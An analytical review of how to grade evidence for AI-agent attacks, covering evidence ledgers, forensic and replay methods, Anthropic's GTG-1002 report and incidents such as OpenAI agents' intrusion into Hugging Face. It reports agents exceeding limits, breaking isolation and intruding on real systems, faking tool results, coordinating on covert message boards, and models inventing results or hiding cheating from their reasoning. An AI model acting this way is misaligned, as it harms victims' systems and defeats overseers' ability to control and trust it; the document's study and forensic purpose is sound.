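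Under Matsuoka's codes, a carefully documented break-in and a barely confirmed one would both be level C. His ledger records the type of source, but not how reliable that source is or how well other evidence supports the claim. In the Taiwan case, for example, the country's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had assisted the intrusion, but the figure of at least 85 compromised accounts comes from a single security firm. Adding two columns, one for reliability and one for credibility, would keep the ministry's confirmation from making the firm's figure look better supported than it is.

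CYFIRMA partly does this by labelling each statement as confirmed, reported or its own assessment, and by splitting any sentence that would mix them. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating the safety controls of AI agents, makes a related distinction between how thoroughly a control was tested and who tested it. Tests by an outside assessor and tests by a fully independent third party earn the same credit for thoroughness, but one of the ratings also requires independence.

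### What can go wrong in a ledger

Matsuoka wrote his paper alone and reports no second coder or measure of agreement. Some of his codes could reasonably have been different. He gave AgentWorm an A because the researchers built the attack and measured it under controlled conditions. But AgentWorm ran on an unmodified framework, and his definition of level B mentions unmodified frameworks that show security-relevant behaviour, so the definitions would also have allowed a B. McHugh gives detailed rules for labelling prompt injections but still expects analysts to disagree about where one of an attacker's goals ends and the next begins.

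When two people code the same sources, the percentage on which they agree can overstate their consistency, because they would agree on some by chance. Suppose that two coders each give an A to 40 of 50 sources and a B to the other ten. If they assigned those grades at random, they would still agree on about 34 sources. If they actually agree on 42, they exceed chance by 8 sources out of a possible 16. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is therefore 0.5, although the raw agreement is 84 per cent.

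Other projects check their coding more thoroughly. For *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), one auditor extracted the answers from every source. A second, blind extraction covered the most important answers for all the incidents and for a sample of the evaluations. Where the two disagreed, the researchers tightened their instructions, then went back to the original documents for the evaluations that mattered most. EuRepoC, a database of cyber incidents, uses a 60-criterion codebook and requires regular review by a second staff member and by outsiders.

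Publishing the ledger, as Matsuoka has done, does much to fix this weakness, because anyone can code the same sources and calculate their agreement with his evidence levels. They should not look at his levels until they have finished, since seeing them first would make them more likely to assign the same ones.

Double counting is also easy to correct once a ledger is public. Matsuoka cites twelve sources for the seven level C entries in his summary of the strongest evidence. Three of those sources describe the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and another three describe one compromised software package. The rule on secondary reports stops extra coverage from raising a grade, but the ledger still has a row for each source, so someone who counted rows would count these two events as six pieces of evidence.

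A column naming the underlying event would solve this, and any reader of the published file could add one. The names have to identify events rather than techniques. McHugh's records are designed to group attacks that work the same way, even if they are worded differently, but two firms that lose money to the same trick have had two separate incidents.

A single row can also hide differences in how well a source supports its claims. An incident report may contain detailed evidence that a password was stolen but only a guess about how the attacker got in. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* warns of "source laundering", in which a publisher's name beside a paragraph makes every sentence in it look supported. It recommends tracing each claim separately to its source. A published ledger helps because readers can follow the web address and compare the listed edges with the source,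 though doing this for every row takes patience.

Publishing the ledger helps less with rows that go out of date. If Matsuoka had finished the ledger in April 2026, it would have had only laboratory evidence for malicious code that persists in an agent's configuration. The worm that raised that evidence to level C appeared in May. Sources also change. The Morris-II results come from the second version of that paper, and Matsuoka warns readers not to attribute them to the first. The security firm Trend Micro corrected its early analysis of how many customers were affected by an intrusion at the software company Vercel.

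Matsuoka's files include a version number and a coding date, so readers can see how old the rows are, but someone still has to revise them. EuRepoC routinely adjusts its scores as new information about old incidents arrives.

Publication helps least with the limits caused by how sources were selected. Matsuoka chose sources because they demonstrated an attack condition, disproved a simplifying assumption, measured a step or described a similar real event. This is a sensible way to show that each step is possible, since one sound demonstration is enough however the reviewer found it, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common different attacks are. For example, nine of the 18 entries in his summary are controlled experiments, but that proportion can't be used to estimate the share of attacks on agents that take place in laboratories.

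He acknowledges that his evidence overrepresents attacks built by researchers and incidents that victims disclosed unusually well. A broader selection would only partly correct this, because the literature has the same slant. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a survey of research on agent security, sorted papers by six types of evidence and found few that drew on deployed systems.

The published file has a row for every source Matsuoka cited, but it omits those he read and didn't cite. Outsiders can use it to challenge any of his grades. To check whether he left out an incident that belonged in the file, they would also need a record of his searches and the sources he rejected.

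## What would prove that a single incident completed every step?

Suppose the import firm wants to prove that an attacker caused its loss in May by planting a note in its agent's memory in March. The firm has the newsletter email, the agent's notes and a bank statement. These don't prove it, because the agent could have taken the account number from somewhere else.

A claim like this has to pass five tests.

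| Test | What it requires | In the import firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for every step | A direct record of each required step | The email, the writing of the note, its retrieval in May and the payment |
| Link between steps | Times, identities or artifacts that tie the steps to one chain of events | The same account number in the email, the note and the payment |
| Cause | Evidence against the rival explanations | The agent would not have paid that account without the note |
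| Human direction | A record of what people chose, approved or did themselves | The clerk asked for the payment but did not supply the account number |
| Outside check | Access to the evidence for someone other than the party making the claim | An independent investigator compares the agent's records with the bank's |

The top three rows expand the condition that Matsuoka sets for grading a whole path as a real incident. Human direction matters because many claims about agents concern how much the agent did by itself. The outside check guards against both honest mistakes and fabrication.

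Each step needs direct evidence, as in Matsuoka's ledger. If reviewers could infer a missing step from the one after it, almost any loss would seem to prove a complete chain.

Timing alone is weak evidence that two steps are connected. The note must come before the payment, but so will hundreds of other messages, and Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the clocks on an agent's components may not be synchronized. Identities are better evidence if each agent has its own login. If the agent uses the clerk's login, the payment record will name only the clerk.

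A similar style of attack is weaker evidence than it used to be that the same group carried out two steps. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), researchers had AI agents imitate five known hacking groups. In the runs that got deep into a network, 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques the agents used were in the official profile of the group they were copying. Two steps that look like the work of one group may therefore come from different attackers.

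The best link is usually an artifact that is unlikely to appear twice by chance, such as the account number. Even this can mislead. If the attacker had sent the number again in a second email in May, the agent could have taken it from there instead of from the March note.

### Telling rival causes apart

At least five technical causes could produce the same payment. Each leaves its own traces, but usually in records that different organisations hold.

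| Possible cause | Record that would reveal it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model weights | Hashes of the model's files, and test runs against a trusted copy | The developer, or the deployer if it runs the model itself |
| Poisoned memory | Dated snapshots of the memory, with a log of every write and read | The deployer or its memory supplier |
| Changed harness | The history of prompts, startup files, add-ons and permissions | The deployer and the makers of the add-ons |
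| One-off prompt injection | The full text the model received, with the source of each part | The deployer and, for a limited time, the developer |
| Ordinary malware | Process, file and network logs from the affected machine | The machine's owner, often the victim |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. If the hash of the firm's model weights matches that of the official release, nobody has swapped the weights since, but the release itself may already have contained a backdoor. Investigators also have to check the other files that come with a model, such as the templates that assemble its prompts, because Matsuoka notes that an altered template can change what the system does while every weight stays the same. They have little precedent to follow, since Matsuoka found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor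 in a released model in the sources he reviewed through 5 August 2026.

To show that an agent retrieved poisoned memory, investigators need a log of its memory reads as well as a snapshot of the memory. A snapshot can show that the false bank details were in the agent's notes in May, but not whether the agent read them. If the log shows no retrieval before the payment, the note did not affect the payment, and the investigators have to look for another cause.

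A changed harness can alter an action after the model has chosen it. Suppose an update to an add-on made it replace a supplier's account number with an attacker's just before payment. The model's log would show a request to pay the supplier, but the bank's records would show a payment to the attacker. Only a log of what each component received and passed on would show where the number changed.

One-off injections and poisoned memories are easy to confuse because both reach the model as text in its context. If the false details had been in the May invoice instead of the March note, the full prompt would have looked much the same. Investigators can tell which words came from the memory and which from the invoice only if the system labels each piece of text with its source when it arrives.

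Malware can bypass the model. If a program on the firm's computer had sent the payment directly, the payment system would record a transfer that the model had not requested. Malware can also use the agent. In August 2025, a malicious version of the Nx software package looked for AI coding tools on the computers it infected and tried to make those tools search for sensitive files. If a tool had run the search, its log would have shown genuine requests to the model, and only the computer's record of which program had started the tool would have pointed to the malware.

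The payment may also have been an honest mistake by the agent or the clerk. Several causes can act together. Ezell and colleagues arrange causes in a chain, from the system's design, through the conditions of its use, to the agent's error. In the import firm's case, the planted note, a harness that allowed payments to new accounts, and a model that relied on its own notes could all have been necessary for the payment to happen. Investigators must then show which of these the attacker supplied.

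### Running the incident again

Records can show that the agent read the note before it paid, but not that it paid because of the note. One way to find out is to run the May session again without it. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a design for investigating groups of agents that uses replays of this kind. The system saves the model's version, its random settings and every response from its tools, so investigators can repeat a session without touching the real bank. The effect of any event X is the difference that removing it makes:

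$$v(X) = P(\text{harm}) - P(\text{harm} \mid X \text{ removed})$$

If the agent pays the attacker in 180 of 200 replays with the note and in none of 200 without it, the note's effect is 0.9. A single replay would prove little. Under this design, investigators count X as a cause only if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect is above a threshold they state with the finding.

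This simple comparison fails if something else was ready to do the same harm. Suppose the firm has a second agent that retries missed payments and reads the same notes. If the investigators remove the first agent, the second pays the attacker. If they remove the second, the first still pays. Each agent seems to have made no difference, although the payment would not have happened without the pair. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect attribution laundering, and they measure it by comparing the effect of removing all the agents, v(A), with the sum of the effects of removing them one at a time:

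$$\rho = \frac{v(A) - \sum_a v(\{a\})}{v(A)}$$

If the payment is certain to go through unless both agents are removed, v(A) is 1, each separate effect is 0, and ρ is 1. If one agent drafts the payment and the other has to send it, removing either prevents the loss, so each separate effect is 1 and ρ is (1 − 2)/1 = −1. When ρ is near 1, testing the agents individually will make each one appear to have played no part in the loss.

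To find out what the first agent contributed, the investigators consider what would have happened without it if the second agent had still done nothing. The second agent did nothing in the actual incident because the invoice had already been paid. Under these conditions, no payment would have been made, so the first agent was a cause.

The reliability of a replay depends on how closely its copy of the system matches the original. Developers sometimes update a hosted model without telling users, and the old version may no longer exist when the investigation starts. In that case, investigators cannot claim causation under this design. If they search for causes and find none, they should report only that they found none within a stated limit, because that result does not clear anyone.

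### What investigators would need someone to have kept

These methods depend on records that someone must decide to keep before an incident. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to save the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, a log of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. The published incident report can be much shorter and omit private material, as long as investigators can obtain the rest on request.

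How long records are kept matters as much as what they contain. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. The attack on the import firm took seven weeks, so under the 30-day default, the developer would have deleted its record of the March email before the money left, and the firm would have had to rely on its own logs.

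Pustozerova and colleagues, whose proposal draws on 23 experts, concentrate on attacks and add records that Ezell and colleagues do not emphasise. They want a log of every memory read and write, the messages between agents, and the full chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task. They would also record how much freedom an agent had by design and how much it used. For example, an agent may be able to publish code by itself, but a person may have approved the publication in a particular incident. A record of who approved what would help settle whether a person directed the agent.

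Even a well-recorded attack may not have to be reported. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's duty to report serious incidents depends on harm, not on compromise. A planted note that nobody has triggered would therefore not have to be reported, even though the evidence is freshest at that stage.

Sardianos and colleagues go further and have the deployer publish a signed statement, before the system starts work, of what it will record. A later investigator can then tell whether a missing record never existed or has disappeared. The statement also limits what an investigation may conclude:

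- A story pieced together from ordinary logs is good only for suggesting hypotheses.
- A sealed log supports a description of what happened.
- A sealed log and successful replays support a claim about cause.
- Naming the person or organisation responsible also requires independent records from separate organisations.

If the deployer sealed nothing in advance, no amount of work afterwards can lift a finding above the lowest level.

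None of the three proposals has yet been shown to work in a real investigation. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, the crafted-email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, but there is too little public information to tell whether the model mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or recognised them and complied anyway. Pustozerova and colleagues call their list preliminary and have not settled which items should be compulsory. Sardianos and colleagues describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system", and do not know whether its logging would be too burdensome for everyday use. The list of records is the soundest part of this work because it follows from the rival causes. The replay method and the measure ρ still need trials on incidents with known causes.

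### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

The agent's explanation of why it paid and the reasoning it wrote down at the time are both worth having, but neither is a reliable account of the cause. A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, and experiments that Ezell and colleagues cite found that written reasoning does not always match what determined the answer. Training can make this mismatch worse. When developers penalised a model for writing about cheating on its tasks, it could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

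Sardianos and colleagues therefore treat an agent's explanation as something the investigation has to explain, not as testimony. It can still provide leads. If the agent wrote in May that it was using "the updated bank details from March", investigators would know which note to look for, but they would still need the memory log to confirm that the note existed and the agent had read it.

Transcripts have a different weakness, which is that someone may have changed them. An agent with access to its own log files can edit them by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. The deployer can edit them too, and may want to if it faces a lawsuit. If investigators receive a transcript as an ordinary text file, they see only its current contents, which may differ from what was originally logged.

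HANSARD uses separate software, rather than the agents, to record every model call, tool use, message between agents, memory write and task handover. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Each entry also has a serial number, so a deleted entry leaves a gap. The recorder regularly publishes a fingerprint of the whole log, which makes it hard to rebuild a false chain later. This protects only the channels that pass through the recorder. An action that takes another route never gets an entry, so it leaves no gap in the serial numbers. If the organisation running the recorder is dishonest, its log may be consistent but false, and only another organisation's records can expose it.

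### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a useful case for these tests because the claim is large and almost all the public evidence comes from one source. Anthropic reported that in mid-September 2025 it detected a spying operation in which a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

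The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. According to Anthropic, Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and sorted the stolen data, doing 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from searching to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

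Claude was the attacker's tool here, and Anthropic describes no dormant instruction or trigger inside it. Claude created a hidden user account in a victim's database, but that gave the attackers lasting access to the victim's system, not to the agent. So even perfect evidence would not make this incident a complete case on Matsuoka's graph. The tests still apply to Anthropic's claim that an AI agent carried out most of an intrusion, from the first search to the theft.

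The 13-page report describes six phases and gives two example timelines. It includes no prompts, logs, file hashes, network addresses or victim names, and does not name the hacking tools.

The report's examples also may not come from the same victim. The network mapping example is from "one of the limited cases of a successful compromise", and the database search example is from "one targeted technology company", but the report does not specify whether these are the same victim. It contains no dated sequence that follows one named or numbered victim from the first scan to the stolen data, so a reader cannot tell whether the AI went through every phase in any single intrusion.

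The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not define what the figure measures. The full report applies it to "tactical operations" and puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". Anthropic's shorter post about the campaign (2025) applies it to the whole campaign and estimates four to six important human decisions per campaign. Five decisions among thousands of requests would be well under 1 per cent, so the figure cannot be a simple count of actions. In the example timelines, people spend 2 to 20 minutes on stages that take Claude one to six hours. The human share of the time is therefore about 1 to 14 per cent, depending on how the ranges are paired.

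Anthropic inferred the AI's share from the speed, number and pattern of requests, and says that the speed "proves the use of an autonomous model". Several requests a second do rule out a person typing each one, but they don't show that the model chose what to do next, because an ordinary program sending it a fixed series of questions could run just as fast. The attackers' own software tracked the attack and managed the move from one phase to the next, so some of the model's apparent independence may have come from that software. Anthropic has the prompts, which would show how much.

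### The dispute over the missing indicators

Security researchers soon objected that Anthropic's report gave them nothing to check. The technology news site The Stack reported that one researcher, who writes as djnn, argued that a threat report should help other organisations find the same attack on their own networks. Such reports usually list indicators of compromise, such as the web domains and file hashes the attackers used, and often the tools and techniques. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one from a month earlier, in which the security firm Volexity gave indicators for another group it believed to be using language models.

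Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. This argument about motive is a good reason to want outside checks, since Anthropic may well benefit if people believe its models are powerful, but it does not show that any particular statement is false. The report also says, awkwardly for Anthropic, that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work. The attackers had to verify Claude's claims, which illustrates why investigators should not rely on an agent's own account.

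The objection about indicators is stronger, though file hashes might have helped little because the attackers relied mostly on common open-source tools. Network addresses could have been more useful. Claude used an outside server to confirm that its attacks had worked, so Anthropic may well have seen that server's address. A company that found the address in its own logs could have confirmed that the attackers had been there.

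Even a full set of indicators would not have settled the most disputed claim. An address in a victim's log shows that someone broke in, but not whether a person or a model chose the method. Volexity, too, had to infer the use of language models from the overall evidence, including the pace of the campaigns and decisions that made no sense. To check Anthropic's figure, outsiders would need prompts and request logs, which threat reports do not normally include.

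Anthropic partly answers its critics in the report, saying it notified affected organisations where appropriate and shared information with the authorities and industry partners. This may have given the victims what they needed, but everyone else still has to take the company's word. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its shorter post from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second, which agrees with the full report.

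Later sources mostly repeat the same account. The entry in MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack techniques makes the campaign sound larger, describing operations up to and including data theft "at approximately 30 entities", although Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of break-ins. The AI Incident Database links 34 reports to this one disclosure. *FragBench* (2026), a study of attacks split into harmless-looking pieces, lists the AI's role as directly observed, citing Anthropic's report. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) says the case "settled a question that had been theoretical" and mentions that a US House committee summoned Anthropic's chief executive to testify. The summons shows that the committee took the report seriously, but not that it had checked the evidence.

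One search of arXiv and one of the open web, both on 4 December 2026, found no independent confirmation. They did not cover congressional testimony, victims' statements or news archives, so confirmation may exist there. In September 2026, Anthropic published another report on misuse. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and threat reports, tags that report with 37 of the groups that Anthropic tracks, but not GTG-1002. The tags may be incomplete, so this is only weak evidence that the report adds nothing about the case.

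| Test | What the public record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for every step | A first-hand description of every phase, without the underlying records | Not passed |
| Link between steps | Examples that may come from different victims | Not passed |
| Cause | A credible account of how the operators misled Claude; no way to separate the model's choices from the harness's | Partly passed |
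| Human direction | A clear list of the decisions people made; a percentage that nobody outside can recalculate | Partly passed |
| Outside check | Private notices to victims and authorities; no public evidence to examine | Not passed |

So the report passes none of the tests in full. It is still a first-hand account from a company that had the relevant logs, which is good reason to believe that someone used Claude in real intrusions. It is much weaker support for the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, and weaker still for the link to the Chinese state, for which it offers no evidence.

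Anthropic could improve most of these results without publishing everything. It could describe one intrusion from start to finish, with dates and a number in place of the victim's name, and let an independent investigator compare the prompts with the victim's logs. Those logs matter because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. In the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, the victim published its side, and Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

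## How far did the closest real incidents get?

None of the five incidents in the table below completes Matsuoka's graph. Mini Shai-Hulud, a software worm observed in May 2026, came closest. It left malicious commands in the settings of coding agents, and those commands ran again when a developer started a new session. The intrusion into Hugging Face two months later lasted longer and is much better documented publicly, but the agents that carried it out were not following a planted rule.

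The grades come from applying Matsuoka's definitions to the public accounts. For every incident except the Hugging Face intrusion, they are based on his summaries of the original reports.

| Condition | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Anthropic test package, disclosed July 2026 | Amazon Q, July 2025 | Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Nx, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the agent | Attacker, no human directing it | Attacker, no human directing it | Intended victim | Victim | Tool of ordinary malware |
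| I, planted rule | Not met | Not met | Met | Met | Not met |
| D, dormancy | Not met | Not met | Met | Met | Not met |
| T, trigger | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| A, authority | Met | Met | Unknown | Met | Unknown |
| W, target within reach | Met | Met | Unknown | Met | Unknown |
| U, failed recovery | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Reach across many agents | Not met | Not met | Unknown | Unknown | Not met |

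All five incidents fail on U because no account describes destruction across many agents that outlasted recovery. Some other entries are debatable, especially in the Mini Shai-Hulud column.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and turned off safeguards that normally block such work. Some tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test.

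Four groups have published evidence about what followed. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first, publishing *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. It added a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August.

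Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day in August. It reports what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The fourth group is an outside threat-intelligence team, apparently from a security vendor. Its article on SC Media analyses files that the agents left in public view.

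Together, these accounts show the agents crossing six boundaries.

| Dates in July | Boundary | Accounts that describe it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Between agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues |
| 8–9 | From OpenAI's test environment to the public internet | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues |
| From 9 | Into outsiders' accounts and a server that a third party rented | OpenAI; Hugging Face; Wijk and colleagues |
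| 11 | Into Hugging Face's production systems | All four groups |
| 11–12 | From single machines to control of whole clusters of them | All four groups |
| By 13 | Into Hugging Face's private source code | OpenAI; Hugging Face |

By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that prepare datasets for display. They went from the first worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories and proposed a change to one, but that change never reached a release.

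The figure of about 17,600 actions comes from Hugging Face, the victim. Its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact number as 17,613 and sorts the actions into nine phases. The company took the actions from the agents' logs on the rented server and matched them with its own records, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The figure therefore covers only what investigators could recover, and it includes work done outside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 4,914 actions for 9 and 10 July. By OpenAI's dates, the agents did not get into the production systems until 11 July, so more than a quarter of the actions came before the break-in.

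### How well the accounts support one another

The best evidence that OpenAI and Hugging Face were investigating the same attack is that their records match. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. It also reported that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

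The outside team's work matters because some of its evidence doesn't depend on either company's word. The agents had used two public repositories to store tools and stolen files, and the team retrieved 510 of the 544 objects it found there. The upload times come from the team's own platform. They span eight hours and 36 minutes, about 8 per cent of a campaign that lasted roughly 108 hours, but include the rapid escalation of 11 July. For everything else, the team relies on what the companies published.

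The accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI and the outside team's article both describe agents trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the correct answer but expected the scorer to reject any answer not obtained in the intended way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

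The two reports also appear to conflict about the quality of the logs. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the fakes they noticed were small trials, and they cannot rule out better ones they missed. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. These statements could both be true if they refer to different logs or different attempts, but neither report explains this, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. Hugging Face's logs and the public files help because investigators can compare them with the transcripts.

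The investigators also had limited independence. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and allowed them to print only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their totals of about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack are therefore estimates. OpenAI's own report gives outsiders even less of the models' reasoning to examine. According to a critical post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, the report quotes essentially none of it.

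Even so, this evidence is far better than the public evidence for GTG-1002, which comes almost entirely from one company's description. The victim and the owner of the agents have each published a timeline, the two timelines have specific credentials and accounts in common, and outsiders have examined some of the stolen files. A reviewer can be confident that agents carried out a real multi-stage intrusion, with no person directing the individual steps.

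### What looked like an implant

Matsuoka reviewed the intrusion before the August reports came out and classed it as a real autonomous intrusion, but not as a backdoor, a prompt injection into the attacking model or a self-replicating worm. The later reports describe several things that resemble the missing conditions more closely than the evidence he had.

One is a set of habits the main model picked up in training. OpenAI had trained the model, an internal research prototype, to be persistent. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI's review found that unauthorised probing of this kind became more common as a training run progressed.

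Since May, agents had been leaving notes for one another on a shared software server. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, but on 8 July agents running the research model, which had trained while the old message board was available, found a new way to exchange notes on another copy of the same software.

This was a lasting behaviour in a model's weights, but it depended on conditions. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from the set that no model had ever solved. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the prompts and harness of a released product.

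The habit should not count as an implant, because nobody hid it in the model to use later and no attacker stood to gain from it. Matsuoka requires a malicious conditional rule, and he lists harmful behaviour that emerges by itself separately from backdoors. A reviewer could still complete the graph by calling the habit an implant and the impossible task its trigger, and I, D, T, A and W would then all hold. But by that standard, almost any bad habit from training would count as a dormant implant.

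None of the accounts rules out a backdoor in the weights. The table uses "not met" instead of "unknown" because training rewards, impossible tasks and messages from other agents explain the incidents without a backdoor.

Another resemblance comes from an attack on OpenAI's own systems, in which agents planted code to run on a later trigger. From 9 July, they worked to replace a trusted software image in OpenAI's store with their own version, which would have run the next time the test started a certain kind of machine. The replacement succeeded, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded it. The planted image, however, was ordinary executable code, and it sat in a software store rather than in an agent.

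Ten days later, agents running a different model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. This resembles dormancy, because the material sat unused until the new agents needed it. But it was not a rule, because it gave them a capability and no instructions.

The message board incident comes closest to meeting the reach condition. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. OpenAI agrees that messages from other agents led models away from their goals.

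Like an agent worm, this activity spread through messages that changed what the next agent did. In a worm, though, each compromised agent has to pass on a planted rule or its trigger. These agents found the board while looking for help with their tasks, and they passed on advice, tools and requests. The activity also depended on agents that were still running, and it fell sharply after many runs ended early on 12 July.

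The agents did little lasting damage to Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. According to Matsuoka, the agents ran potentially destructive cloud commands in a mode that only simulates the result.

### A package that escaped from a test

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them with access.

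In one of these tests, instructions from an invented company mentioned a software package that did not exist. Matsuoka recounts that the model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of these was a security company's scanner, where the package collected credentials and sent them to a place the model had set up. The model then used those credentials to get into further systems.

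This attack was short but complete, from publication to theft to further access. Matsuoka calls it the feared composition in miniature, because something an agent made in a supposedly simulated task spread through a trusted channel and did real harm. That comparison is generous, because the package was ordinary code and the agent was the attacker. Nothing in Matsuoka's account suggests that the 15 systems were running agents, let alone agents that stored a rule for later.

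Matsuoka describes stolen credentials from only one of the 15 systems. The package reached the other 14 too, but that is not evidence of 14 more thefts, because security scanners often run unfamiliar packages on purpose.

Similar failures occurred in other tests. In one run by the security company Irregular, an invented target had the same name as a real internet domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site and used credentials it found there. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access but told them to attack only a simulated network, and in two cases a model used real outside accounts or services. None of these failures required a planted rule. They are evidence for the authority condition, because a sentence in a prompt did not stop the agents from acting on systems they could reach.

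### A destructive instruction that never ran

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that developers install as an editor extension. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add an instruction to the extension's source code, and Amazon's build process included it in official release 1.84.0. The instruction was for the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. According to Matsuoka, Amazon Web Services determined that a syntax error had prevented the instruction from running, and replaced the release with a clean one.

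The case is strong evidence for the first part of Matsuoka's pre-release route, because the company's own update channel delivered the instruction and the attacker did not have to reach each developer. It is weaker evidence for dormancy. The instruction was part of installed software, so it would have outlasted a session, but nothing in Matsuoka's account suggests it was waiting for a particular signal.

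The attack failed before a harness could refuse the deletion, so the entry for authority has to be "unknown", and the failure isn't evidence of how well agents resist such instructions. With correct syntax, the model might have refused, the harness might have asked the developer for permission, or the instruction might have deleted files on many machines. Matsuoka concludes that safety depended on the attacker's mistake and not on any limit to the agent's authority.

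### Coding agents as hiding places and as tools

Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. Once on a developer's machine, it changed the settings of a coding agent and a code editor so that its program would run when a session began or a folder opened. That program searched for credentials again and looked for other repositories where it could leave the same settings.

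Four of Matsuoka's conditions follow fairly directly from the incident. Something malicious stayed in the harness (I), it outlasted the session (D), an ordinary event triggered it (T), and the software ran it with the developer's permissions (A). The worm could also write to other repositories, which satisfies W if those repositories matter to their owners.

Matsuoka includes ordinary executable hooks, commands that software runs automatically at set moments, among the places where a dormant rule can live. If hooks count as implants in general, they should count here too, even though the model did nothing. The harness ran the program before the developer typed anything, so the attack would have worked with any model, or with none.

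The worm still does not complete the graph, because Matsuoka reports stolen credentials and spread but no mass deletion. He counts packages rather than agents, so nobody can compare the worm's reach with a threshold number of agents. The worm would also fail the narrower wording of his main finding, which requires models to play a part in the spread, because it spread by copying files.

An earlier worm, Shai-Hulud 2.0, did include a destructive step, a command to wipe the user's home directory if the worm could neither spread nor send out stolen data. In November 2025 it compromised 796 npm packages with a combined total of more than 20 million weekly downloads. Matsuoka found no evidence that every infection ran the command, and the attack did not involve a model. Together, the two worms cover most of the graph, but the wipe and the persistence in an agent's settings come from separate incidents.

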